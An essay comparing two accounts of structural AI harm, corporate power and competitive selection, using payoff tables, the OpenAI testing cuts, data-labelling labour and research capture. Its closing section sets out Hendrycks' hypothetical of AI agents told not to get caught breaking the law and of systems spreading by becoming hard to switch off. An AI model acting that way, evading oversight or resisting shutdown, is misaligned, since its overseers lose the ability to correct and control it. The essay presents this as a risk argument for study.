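# Corporate power or competition: two explanations of structural AI harm

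## Two explanations of structural AI harm

Artificial intelligence can do harm without a malfunction or a malicious user. A firm may release a product too early because a rival is about to release one. An employer may install monitoring software because other employers in the trade already have it. Researchers call this kind of harm structural, and they disagree about its cause. Critics of the AI industry attribute it to ownership, because a few corporations and investors control the technology and run it for profit in an already unequal society. Many researchers in AI safety attribute it to competition, which puts any firm or state that holds back at a disadvantage. The two explanations overlap, but in some cases they support opposite policies.

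A hypothetical case shows how the two explanations differ. Three firms are about to finish AI systems of similar ability, and each must decide how long to test before release. Six months of testing would find most of the dangerous faults, while six weeks would find only the obvious ones. None of the managers wants to sell a dangerous product, but the firm that releases first wins customers who will be slow to leave and gets the first pick of scarce chips and engineers.

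Two firms are enough to show the problem, though formal models can include more. Each cell in the table below lists firm A's profit first and firm B's second.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts testing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns 0 by testing and 1 by cutting. A earns more by cutting in both cases, and so does B, because its payoffs are the same. Both therefore cut and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested fully.

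Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the same table with letters in place of numbers. They describe the outcome as a race to the bottom on safety, which is a collective action problem: every firm would be better off if all of them held back, yet each expects to gain by not doing so. They also give a condition for restraint. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will test fully. A tests only if

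3p + 0(1 − p) > 4p + 1(1 − p).

The left side comes to 3p and the right side to 3p + 1, so cutting wins by 1 whatever p is. With these numbers, more trust between the firms changes nothing. A could be certain of B's good faith and still gain by cutting. (Repeated dealings are kinder. Askell and colleagues point out that firms which meet again and again can reward restraint and retaliate against its absence.)

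Changing the payoffs does help. If a law subtracts 2 from the payoff of any firm that cuts testing, the 4 becomes 2 and the 1 becomes −1, and full testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Such a law is a common rule, a binding limit that applies to all rivals, so that none is put at a disadvantage by obeying it. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also hurry to market, avoid a race to the bottom for a similar reason: regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the seller.

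Firms also differ in slack, the room to give up short-term advantage without losing their position. If A were a year ahead, it would lose few customers by testing for a few extra months, so its payoff of 0 would rise. It would also gain little by hurrying, so its payoff of 4 would fall. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. Their whole analysis assumes that being first is worth a good deal, but they concede that this may be false, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

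Something close to the invented case happened in April 2025. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week, as the company tried to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks. The company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a policy that matches the right-hand column of the table.

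*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions to the clause that cite both competition and corporate power. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, saw a race to the bottom speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said in a single message that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that it was turning into a for-profit surveillance business. The episode cannot settle which is the deeper cause, because a short testing period looks the same from outside whether rivals forced it or investors wanted it.

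### Who set the payoffs?

A critic of corporate power can accept these payoffs and ask what produced them. An early release is worth 4 because investors reward growth, the law lets the firm keep what it gains, and the firm doesn't have to pay for the damage. People made those arrangements and could change them. The political economist Susan Strange used the term structural power for the ability to shape the frameworks within which others act, rather than to sway a particular decision. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to AI and locates such power in control over infrastructure, deployment, finance and rules. For a critic who takes this view, the managers choosing a strategy matter less than the people who set the payoffs.

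Some companies may even profit in every cell. If A and B both rent their computers from one cloud company, that company collects rent whether or not they test. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the industry, names the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). This is market concentration, in which a few firms hold most of a market or of an input such as chips or cloud computing. *Artificial Power* argues that the largest firms gain from the construction of data centres even if the AI boom fails.

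The table counts only profit, so it leaves out anything that never reaches a firm's accounts. To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that firms seek only profit. They say they do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A critic would go further and argue that the table counts profit because shareholders own the firms, and that a public laboratory might count something else.

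Workers and users have no row or column, though they bear losses. A third number in each cell can show those losses: 0 if both firms test, −3 if one cuts, and −6 if both do. When both firms cut, they earn 2 between them, while workers and users lose 6. That loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those whose choices caused it. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that a court buys to predict whether an accused person will reoffend before trial, where the software's biases hurt the accused rather than the court. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that developers, corporations and regulators decide how AI systems work and know most about them, while the people most affected often have no part in the decision. The AI Now Institute likewise says that AI is mostly used "on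 us, not by us".

Suppose the table gave each firm a payoff of 3.5 instead of 1 when both cut testing, perhaps because customers cannot tell a tested system from an untested one. The firms would no longer face a collective action problem, since both would prefer cutting together to testing together, but outsiders would still lose 6. Askell and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that a race to the bottom is a collective action problem for the producers only if they too would rather avoid its outcome. Much of the dispute between the two explanations is about what payoff firms get when they all cut testing.

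### How "structure" entered the discussion

In the 2010s, writers on AI risk mostly divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent though disputed reading, interlocking timetables helped to bring on the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared the situation to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off.

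Structural explanations of AI harm cover two directions of influence. AI can change the situation in which people act, for instance by making nuclear forces easier to find, which can tempt a frightened state to strike first. The existing situation can also change what people do with AI, as it did before a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

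Zwetsloot and Dafoe count both the external pressure from the market and the internal pressure on careers as structural. Their leading example therefore does not favour either explanation, because part of the pressure came from rivals and the rest from a superior with power over the budget. They differ from the industry's critics on monopoly, which they treat as a possible result of AI if the technology favours large firms. The AI Now Institute holds that monopoly came first, and that the field developed in a way that suited the few dominant companies that controlled the data, computers and talent.

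*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke, with Jess Whittlestone, 2022) defines a structural factor more precisely, as an incentive that makes even competent and well-meaning actors more likely to do harm. To be fair to both explanations, the definition should also include ownership and rules. A structural cause is then a feature of the arrangement among actors (ownership, incentives, rules, rivalry) that makes harm likely whoever fills the roles. In the testing case, if both firms replaced their managers with more scrupulous people who answered to the same investors and faced the same rival, and testing still shrank, the cause would be structural.

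Clarke also warned against asking what share of AI risk is structural. Incentives, incompetence and malice usually mix, so structure works better as a way of looking at a harm than as a box to put it in. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, nonetheless built a classification on Clarke's work, and his revised version of May 2025 has three parts:

- Antecedent structural causes come before the AI hazard. Kilian's example is nearly the testing case: a firm under economic or geopolitical pressure releases an unsafe model before thorough testing.
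- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology, as when social media algorithms gradually shift what users believe and want.
- Deleterious feedback loops run both ways. Firms hurry to stay ahead, states pour in money because they fear other states, and the money lets the firms hurry more.

Kilian admits that which comes first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. His feedback loop also includes corporate power. Urgency pushes governments towards the leading firms' products, which strengthens those firms and makes the state depend on them. He calls this a subtle form of state capture. More generally, capture occurs when firms shape the research, regulation or public debate that is meant to scrutinise them.

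A reader commenting on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk, noticed a drawback of the word "structural". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, but "structural" sounds as if no one in particular was in the wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a study of how researchers rank AI systems, borrows a distinction from the political philosopher Maeve McKeown between pure structural injustice, which no single actor creates, avoidable injustice, which nobody designed to do harm but somebody could change, and deliberate injustice, which powerful agents keep going for their own gain. On this view, a harm can be structural and someone can still be answerable for it. If firms A and B really cannot escape the payoffs in their table, their case is close to pure. If they or their investors could change the payoffs and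 prefer not to, it is avoidable at best.

### The two accounts

In the political-economy account, structural AI harm comes from concentrated ownership and control, the pursuit of profit and existing hierarchies. The owners of models and data centres decide what to build and whom to use it on, so the losses fall on people with little say in those decisions. Firms do compete, but ownership shapes how they compete. This account is common among antitrust and labour-rights advocates and critical scholars of technology. For example, _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (2026) follows the economist Daron Acemoglu in blaming the way firms commercialise AI rather than automation itself, and calls for antitrust law and protection for workers and consumers.

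On the competitive-selection account, structural AI harm comes from rivalry that rewards harmful conduct and removes or weakens those who refrain. Actors race, each speeding up because it expects the others to. Practices also spread by selection, because those who adopt them grow, survive or attract imitators, whether or not anyone intends the result. On this account, new owners who faced the same rivals would soon behave like the old ones. Researchers in AI safety and governance tend to hold this view. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, which critics of the industry may find telling, though the soundness of the argument doesn't depend on where they worked.

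Many authors accept both explanations. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) attributes the AI race to global politics and a poorly governed market economy, and says in the same passage that commercial interests override public ones. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list both race dynamics and corporate indifference among the factors that make every AI risk worse. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, one participant traced severe harms to corner-cutting under competition, while another comment linked the race to giant companies' lobbying for deregulation.

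Both explanations can be true, since a harm can have two causes, but they make different predictions about, for example, a merger of firms A and B. With the original numbers, the merged firm earns 6 by testing both systems and 2 by cutting both tests, so it tests, and reducing rivalry reduces the harm. With 3.5 in the last cell, it earns 6 by testing and 7 by cutting, so the harm survives the merger and the public now faces a single, larger company. Even Askell and colleagues remark that a firm able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop its systems responsibly, though it would still have some.

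The two explanations also support conflicting remedies. The competitive-selection account supports an agreement between A and B to test for six months. An antitrust authority may see two rivals agreeing to delay their products, and a critic of the industry may see a cartel using safety as a justification. That critic favors breaking up the largest firms, but this could leave more competitors in the race, each with less slack. The AI Now Institute argues that the industry uses talk of an arms race with China to win public support and avert regulation. If so, a government that relaxes its rules to help its own firms keep up is rewarding lobbying. But ignoring the race, if the institute is wrong, leaves each firm with the same reason to cut its testing.

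## The case that ownership and power cause the harm

Before firms A and B could decide how long to test, they had to find investors, rent computers and hire people to label their data. Proponents of the political-economy account look at these earlier steps because each one gave someone other than the managers a say in what the firms would build. They describe four ways ownership leads to harm. A few companies own the chips, cloud computing and data, so they can set terms for everyone else. Owners use AI to replace and monitor workers because they keep the savings. The harm falls on people with little power to refuse it. The industry also pays for much of the research and lobbying that shape what the public knows and what the law allows.

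*Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's June 2025 report, makes all of these arguments and is still the institute's latest general survey. Its 2026 publications cover narrower subjects, and include an April toolkit for states and cities that want to stop the spread of data centres. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Amba Kak, who co-directs the institute, recalled the decision in 2023 to name concentrated tech power as the key challenge. The institute's reports present a good deal of evidence for that claim, but they aren't designed to test whether something else, such as rivalry, would explain the same facts.

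### Control of chips, cloud and data

The largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent these from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud company can ask a developer that depends on it for more than rent, and the best-known case is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI got computing at a fraction of its cost, and in return promised Microsoft billions of dollars in cloud spending and a share of its future revenue. By early 2025 Microsoft had a claim on 20% of that revenue and access to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI also had to use Microsoft's cloud for the service that connects other companies' software to its models, and Microsoft could, in effect, block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. A cloud company with a claim on a developer's revenue wants that developer to grow fast,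 whether or not the developer has rivals.

Some of this has changed. Microsoft agreed to a restructuring in October 2025 that left it with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI has since begun to sell its models through Amazon's cloud as well. Microsoft evidently had less control over OpenAI than it seemed to, but OpenAI escaped its dependence on Microsoft by turning to another cloud giant.

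AI Now also argues that new cloud companies do little to loosen this hold. Its example is CoreWeave, a young firm with backing from the chipmaker Nvidia. When CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in 2025, its financial documents showed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on large technology companies such as Microsoft, with which it was supposed to compete. (It later signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta, which spread the risk without taking it far outside the same circle.)

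Control of data and of access to customers works in a similar way. Google could put its Gemini model into a search engine that already had an enormous audience, and in 2024 a federal court found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Meta can use the photos and videos people upload to Facebook and Instagram without paying for them. A small company with a better model would still have to find its own data and persuade people to leave the products they use every day.

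Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the messaging service Signal, made a historical version of this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She attributed the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade mainly to concentrated data and computing power rather than to scientific breakthroughs. That claim is too strong, because the transformer, a 2017 design that underlies most current language models, was a real advance in method. But Google researchers invented it, so it hardly weakens her point about who controls the field.

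Anyone can now download a capable AI model free of charge, but Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* that this doesn't end corporate control, because building and selling AI also takes data, human labour, software tools and computing power. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and adapt the model but can't train its successor without these other ingredients. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not the training data, and its licence required the very largest companies to ask permission. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main toolkits for building models, came from Meta and Google, so volunteers who improve the toolkits also improve systems that those companies use.

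Widder and his co-authors accept that open models bring real benefits, such as reuse and outside inspection. So does Whittaker, in *Open Source*, a 2026 interview for an AI Now series. A factory can run an open model on its own premises and keep its data confidential. Signal uses a small open model to find and blur faces in photos without sending the photos anywhere. She complains that governments outside the United States and China treat open models as a way to become independent, although those governments still lack the infrastructure and the distribution networks.

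The argument was easier to make when Meta was the main supplier of open models. Chinese companies now release many of the strongest ones, so a government that dislikes one supplier can turn to another. This gives it some bargaining room, although it still has to buy or rent the computers that run the models.

### Who decides what AI is for

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2023) argue in *Power and Progress* that owners and workers often want different things from AI. If so, it matters more who controls the inputs. They see the direction of technology as a choice, made mostly by people with money and influence. In their view, the same research effort can produce machines that replace people or tools that make people more useful.

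Acemoglu and Johnson dispute the belief that higher productivity eventually raises wages. For wages to rise, a new technology must make an additional worker more valuable to the employer, and workers must have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. A machine that replaces workers can raise output per person without giving the employer a reason to hire anyone. They find long periods in which owners kept most of the benefit, including the early decades of the Industrial Revolution in Britain.

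A small example shows how an owner's choice can hurt everyone else. An employer pays a worker 100 for a job that a machine could do for 95. If replaced, the worker would earn 80 in their next best job. The employer could instead buy a tool that lets the worker produce 12 more, after the cost of the tool, and the worker could claim 8 of that.

| | Employer's gain | Worker's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
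| Machine replaces the worker | 5 | −20 | −15 |
| Tool helps the worker | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The employer buys the machine to gain 1 extra unit of profit. The example includes no rival, and a monopolist with the same costs would do the same. But the example also poses a problem for the political-economy account, because stronger bargaining over wages can make replacement more attractive. If the worker were too weak to claim any of the 12, the employer would keep it all and would prefer the tool. The argument therefore requires workers to have a say over the technology as well as their pay.

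An employer likewise gains from monitoring workers more closely, even when the total gain is small. Katie Wells of the AI Now Institute studies apps that hire nurses by the shift. For *Uber for Nursing* (2024), she and Funda Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who found work this way. The apps rate workers and match them to shifts, and on some of them nurses win a shift by offering to work for less. The nurses do compete with one another, but under rules that the app's owner wrote. Twenty-nine interviews can show how such a system works, but not how common its harms are.

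*Artificial Power* also cites programmers whose employers pressured them to use AI coding assistants, and a 2024 report that such assistants helped little if at all. Coding assistants have improved greatly since then. This makes the problem Acemoglu and Johnson describe more serious, because an employer gains more by replacing programmers with software that works.

### Who bears the costs

AI harms some people before a model has produced any output, so an inquiry that starts with a model's bad answer will miss those harms. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford describes AI as an extractive industry. Drawing on visits and historical research, she traces the technology back to a lithium mine in Nevada, to warehouses and to the collections of photographs that researchers used as training data.

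Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they take resources that belong to others, depend on cheap labour far from their headquarters, and justify themselves by the need to beat a worse empire. Her interviewees included Kenyans who had prepared data for OpenAI.

Billy Perrigo of *Time* had reported on that work in January 2023. OpenAI wanted a filter that would recognise abusive text, so it hired Sama, an outsourcing company, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled thousands of examples, including descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Several said that the work had damaged their mental health. Sama replied that the rate also covered managers, offices and benefits, and that workers could earn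 as much as $3.74 an hour after tax.

An economist might object that the workers took these jobs because their other options were worse. Hao answers that companies seek out people in that position. In 2022 she and Andrea Paola Hernández reported on labelling companies that had recruited heavily in Venezuela during its economic collapse, when many educated people had internet access and almost no income. In that case, a low wage reflects how bad the workers' alternatives are and is a poor measure of the harm the work does.

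OpenAI signed its contracts with Sama in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT set off the present commercial race, so that race can't explain the low pay. Competition between outsourcing companies for contracts still might explain it.

Since then, developers have increasingly paid doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check difficult examples, often at good rates. Labellers in Kenya have formed an association led by Joan Kinyua, who contributed to the same 2026 AI Now Institute series as Whittaker and Hao. People who still do the worst-paid work are now better placed to complain about it publicly.

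### Capture of research and regulation

Whittaker's 2021 essay explains why she doesn't expect outsiders to be able to study these harms freely, or governments to act on the findings. If both happened, ownership might do limited damage. Research on large models requires computing that universities can't afford, so academics turn to companies for access, grants and part-time jobs. People who depend on a company have reason to be careful about criticising it. Whittaker compares this with the American military's past influence over universities. She warns that the public and policymakers may lose knowledge about AI's harms just when they need it most.

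One well-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She says that Google fired her, and Google says that it accepted her resignation. Quartz's *The dangers of letting Google lead AI research* treated the episode as a warning because Google and its sister company DeepMind together published twice as much at the main AI conferences as any other company or university. Google had made criticism riskier for its researchers, and Gebru's job there ended, but the paper was still published and became one of the most famous in the field.

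Companies have also funded some of the researchers whose job is to criticise them. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) studied a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, focusing on a 2021 paper that audited the hiring software of a company called pymetrics. Pymetrics had paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Medicine and public health have long dealt with the conflicts of interest that arise when a company pays for tests of its own products, and Young and colleagues want AI research to learn from that experience.

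*Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not count as high-risk by default. The final law did not classify them as high-risk by default, but it put separate duties on their makers, so OpenAI got only part of what it wanted. Lobbying shows that a company tried to influence a law, but to show capture, a critic must also show that the law would otherwise have been different, which is much harder. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) set out to map the industry's interference and governments' complicity in it. The lobbying has continued. When OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote an essay that touched on the 2028 American election, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute described it as a private company promoting policies for its own benefit.

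### What influential papers value

Stories like Gebru's could be exceptions. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) looked for a wider pattern in the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable, more than 3,500 sentences. They began with a short list of ethical principles and added new values as they found them.

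The most common values were technical. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (success on new data or tasks) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15% explained how the work would meet a social need, and only 4% did so rigorously. Two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of them went beyond a mention.

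Birhane and colleagues argue that the technical values favour those who already have resources. Their best example is efficiency, which in these papers usually meant the ability to train larger models on more data. The companies with the most computers gain most from that kind of efficiency. Efficient methods could also help a poor laboratory or a hospital with old computers, but only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued methods that need few resources.

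The same companies became much more visible over the decade, as the researchers found when they recorded who wrote and paid for the papers.

| Share of the papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| an author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| an author from a "Big Tech" company | 13% | 47% |
| corporate authors or corporate funding | 45% | 79% |

The readings are fairly reliable. Two people independently read 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time on which values were present. That figure overstates their reliability, because most values are absent from most papers and readers would often agree by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.45, which counts as moderate. Agreement was better on the discussion of harms (0.79) and on the ranking of the values (0.80).

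Birhane's sample is less representative. It consists of highly cited papers, chosen to show what the field rewards, and companies write a larger share of these than of ordinary papers. An earlier count found corporate authors on 30% to 35% of all papers at the two conferences in 2019, compared with 55% in Birhane's sample for 2018 and 2019. The figure of two papers in 100 is also out of date, because NeurIPS began to require statements about social impact after the period of the study. Corporate dominance has grown since then. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief #194* cites Stanford's estimate that companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025.

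Birhane and colleagues call the two trends consistent with each other, but leave it to other authors to say whether corporate money caused the field to hold these values. Academic rivalry could also push performance to the top of the list, because a researcher who needs a job has to beat the best published result, whoever owns the computers. One way to test whether corporate money is the cause would be to compare the values of papers with and without corporate funding. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which builds software to detect values in far larger collections of papers, lists the link with funding as a subject for future work.

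### Would more competition help?

Critics of the industry agree that power causes the harm, but they disagree about whose power. Anti-monopoly writers blame firms that have too few rivals. They argue that a dominant firm can raise prices, bury competitors' products and ignore complaints, and that it would behave better if customers and workers could go elsewhere. Writers on labour see the main conflict as one between employers and workers. They point out that ten competing employers can all install the same monitoring software, and that each may have less money to spend on wages than a monopolist. Writers who start from race and colonialism see a hierarchy older than the firms. They expect new owners to reproduce it unless the people at the bottom gain power, which is why Pratyusha Kalluri, one of Birhane's co-authors, proposed in 2020 that people ask how any AI system shifts power.

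The Kenyan contract shows where they disagree. An anti-monopolist would want more companies to hire labellers, since employers who compete for workers have to pay them better. A union organiser might expect more outsourcing companies to bid for OpenAI's business, pushing the rate down from $12.50 to perhaps $9, and pay with it. Either can be right, depending on whether jobs or workers are scarce. In Nairobi there were many more workers than jobs. A critic of colonialism would ask why the work of reading about abuse went to Nairobi at all, even if the pay doubled.

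Face recognition divides them in another way. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photo. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When researchers retested the same companies' systems about a year later, all three had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Publicity about a measurable fault had made the companies improve, as believers in competition would hope. Many anti-racist critics thought the improvement missed the point, because police could now use more accurate systems on the same neighbourhoods.

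The AI Now Institute belongs partly to each group. It celebrates antitrust cases against Google and Meta, although a judge has since ruled for Meta and another has declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. But it also rejects the industry's entire push towards ever larger models. Someone who holds both views can't be satisfied with ten firms building such models instead of five, so breaking up the largest companies would be useful to them only as a step towards building something else.

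### Can power explain any outcome?

Explanations based on corporate power can become too flexible. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match OpenAI's latest with far less computing, and Nvidia lost almost 17% of its market value in a day. This seemed to undercut the theory that a few firms are powerful because they control scarce computing. AI Now replied, in a chapter titled "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", that cloud companies benefit either way. If computing stays scarce, they control the supply, and if it becomes cheap, people use more AI and the cloud companies sell more computing. A critic could object that this argument counts either outcome as support for the theory.

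The reply has some basis in the economic observation that people may use more of a resource in total when each use becomes cheaper, though this is true of only some resources. AI Now also points out that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day Nvidia's fell, as we would expect if cheap models help the companies that own the products and have the customers. But shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company, two of the three cloud giants in AI Now's argument, fell that day, and one day's trading is weak evidence in any case.

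A better defence makes the claim comparative. If power causes the harm, a change in who holds power should change the harm even if competition stays the same. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 comes close to such a case. The studios competed with each other before and after the strike, but their use of AI changed once the writers had gained a say over it. The contract the writers won bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from using AI-written text to cut their pay or credit.

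The contract covered all the major studios at once, so it is not a clean test. Someone who blames competitive selection would also have expected a common rule to succeed. The evidence would have been stronger if the writers had won the same terms from a single studio and that studio had then prospered, because rivalry could not have been what kept the others from offering them.

### Why spend so much without a profit?

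On the political-economy account, firms do harm in pursuit of profit, yet some of the leading ones have lost enormous sums. *Artificial Power* itself reports that OpenAI lost $5 billion in a year and that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion. It also claims that no profitable use of the technology exists or is in sight. That claim is much weaker now that the leading developers' sales have grown many times over, but their spending has grown too, so higher sales don't necessarily mean profits.

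AI Now answers that developers and infrastructure owners are in different positions. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in a developer, which spends it all on the cloud company's computers, and providing the computing costs the cloud company 6. If the developer fails, the cloud company has already got its 10 back as revenue, so it loses 6, where an ordinary investor would lose 10. If the developer succeeds and the stake becomes worth 30, the cloud company gains 24 and the ordinary investor gains 20. The arrangement makes the gamble more attractive to the cloud company than to an ordinary investor. AI Now concludes from such arrangements that "the house always wins", although in this example the cloud company still loses money if the developer fails.

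The argument is stronger when it is about who else would lose money. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, Sarah Myers West, the institute's other director, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the AI industry endangers the American economy whether or not there is a bubble. In a statement from the same hearing, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said that AI companies were borrowing more than a trillion dollars. Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which themselves borrow from banks, so she feared that a collapse could damage ordinary people's retirement savings. This is a politician's forecast, but if she is right, the owners keep any profits while sharing any losses with people who never agreed to the bet. A firm can rationally gamble on those terms even if it expects to lose money in most years.

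AI Now also offers a simpler motive, fear of missing out. Its chapter on the market says that this fear seems to drive companies more than sound business judgement does, because every competitive company now feels that it must have an AI strategy. Whittaker describes the same fear among chief executives. This is a fear of what rivals will do, and it seems to affect even the companies that AI Now considers too powerful for anyone to challenge.

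## The case that competition selects for harmful conduct

Competition can change an industry even when firms ignore their rivals. Suppose that some companies selling AI tutors to schools check the tutors' answers for errors, while others skip the checks and spend the money on advertising. If the companies that skip the checks win more customers, more pupils will use unchecked tutors every year, even though no company has changed its practices and nobody wanted this result. According to the competitive-selection account, much of the harm from AI arises through this kind of selection, without companies deliberately rushing to beat one another.

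### How a careless practice spreads

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out conditions for selection that don't mention genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates them as variation, retention and differential fitness. In the market for tutors, companies differ in whether they check answers (variation), they mostly keep their habits from quarter to quarter (retention), and those that skip the checks grow faster (differential fitness). Selection stops if any condition fails. If every company decided at random each quarter whether to check, those that skipped the checks would still grow faster that quarter, but the habit would not last long enough to spread.

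The speed depends on the gap between the growth rates. Say the careless companies start with 10% of the market and grow 8% a quarter, while the careful ones grow 5%. The ratio of careless to careful business starts at 1 to 9, and each quarter multiplies it by 1.08/1.05. The two groups are equal after n quarters, where

(1.08/1.05)ⁿ = 9, so n = ln 9 / ln(1.08/1.05) ≈ 78.

That is nineteen and a half years. If the careless companies grew 30% a quarter, they would reach half the market in about two and a half years.

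| Quarter | Careless share, growing 8% against 5% | Careless share, growing 30% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 13% | 48% |
| 20 | 16% | 89% |
| 40 | 26% | over 99% |
| 78 | 50% | nearly 100% |

The careful companies grow at the same 5% in both columns, and their managers may not notice a problem. In the slow case they may be right not to worry, because few AI products stay the same for nineteen years, and a new technology, a law or a scandal would probably interrupt the process. In the fast case the market could change before a legislature finished debating a bill. Anyone who claims that competition selects for a certain harm should therefore say how large the growth advantage is, but proponents of the account seldom do.

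Imitation can make a careless practice spread faster. If the growth rates stay at 8% and 5% but one-twentieth of the careful business switches to the careless practice each quarter, the careless share reaches half in about 10 quarters instead of 78. In this case, though, people copy the practice on purpose, so they could also decide not to.

The economist Armen Alchian (1950) gave the classic account of selection in markets in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Economists had assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics had replied that managers know too little about the future to do so. Alchian accepted the criticism but thought many of the economists' predictions could still hold. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Anyone who knew which road had petrol could predict where the traffic would be later,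 even though no driver had planned well. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit stay in business while the others disappear, so the survivors look as if they had worked out how to maximise profit. Alchian added that unsure managers imitate successful firms, often badly, and that a bad copy sometimes turns out to be an improvement.

In Alchian's account, the market selects for profit, so it selects for harmful conduct only where that conduct is profitable. If schools could easily tell a checked tutor from an unchecked one, companies that check their tutors might grow faster, and the same process would make checking more common.

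### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applies this reasoning to AI systems themselves. He imagines companies giving their AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more. Its owner expands, other companies copy it, and later agents have weaker limits.

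Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If one system is easy to switch off and another has become part of a company's daily work, people will switch off the first more often, and the second will still be there to copy.

He expects AI systems to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many kinds of system. Developers build new models from the designs, data and training methods of old ones. Some models will sell better than others. Selection could also work much faster than in animals, because AI systems that designed their own successors might produce many generations in a day.

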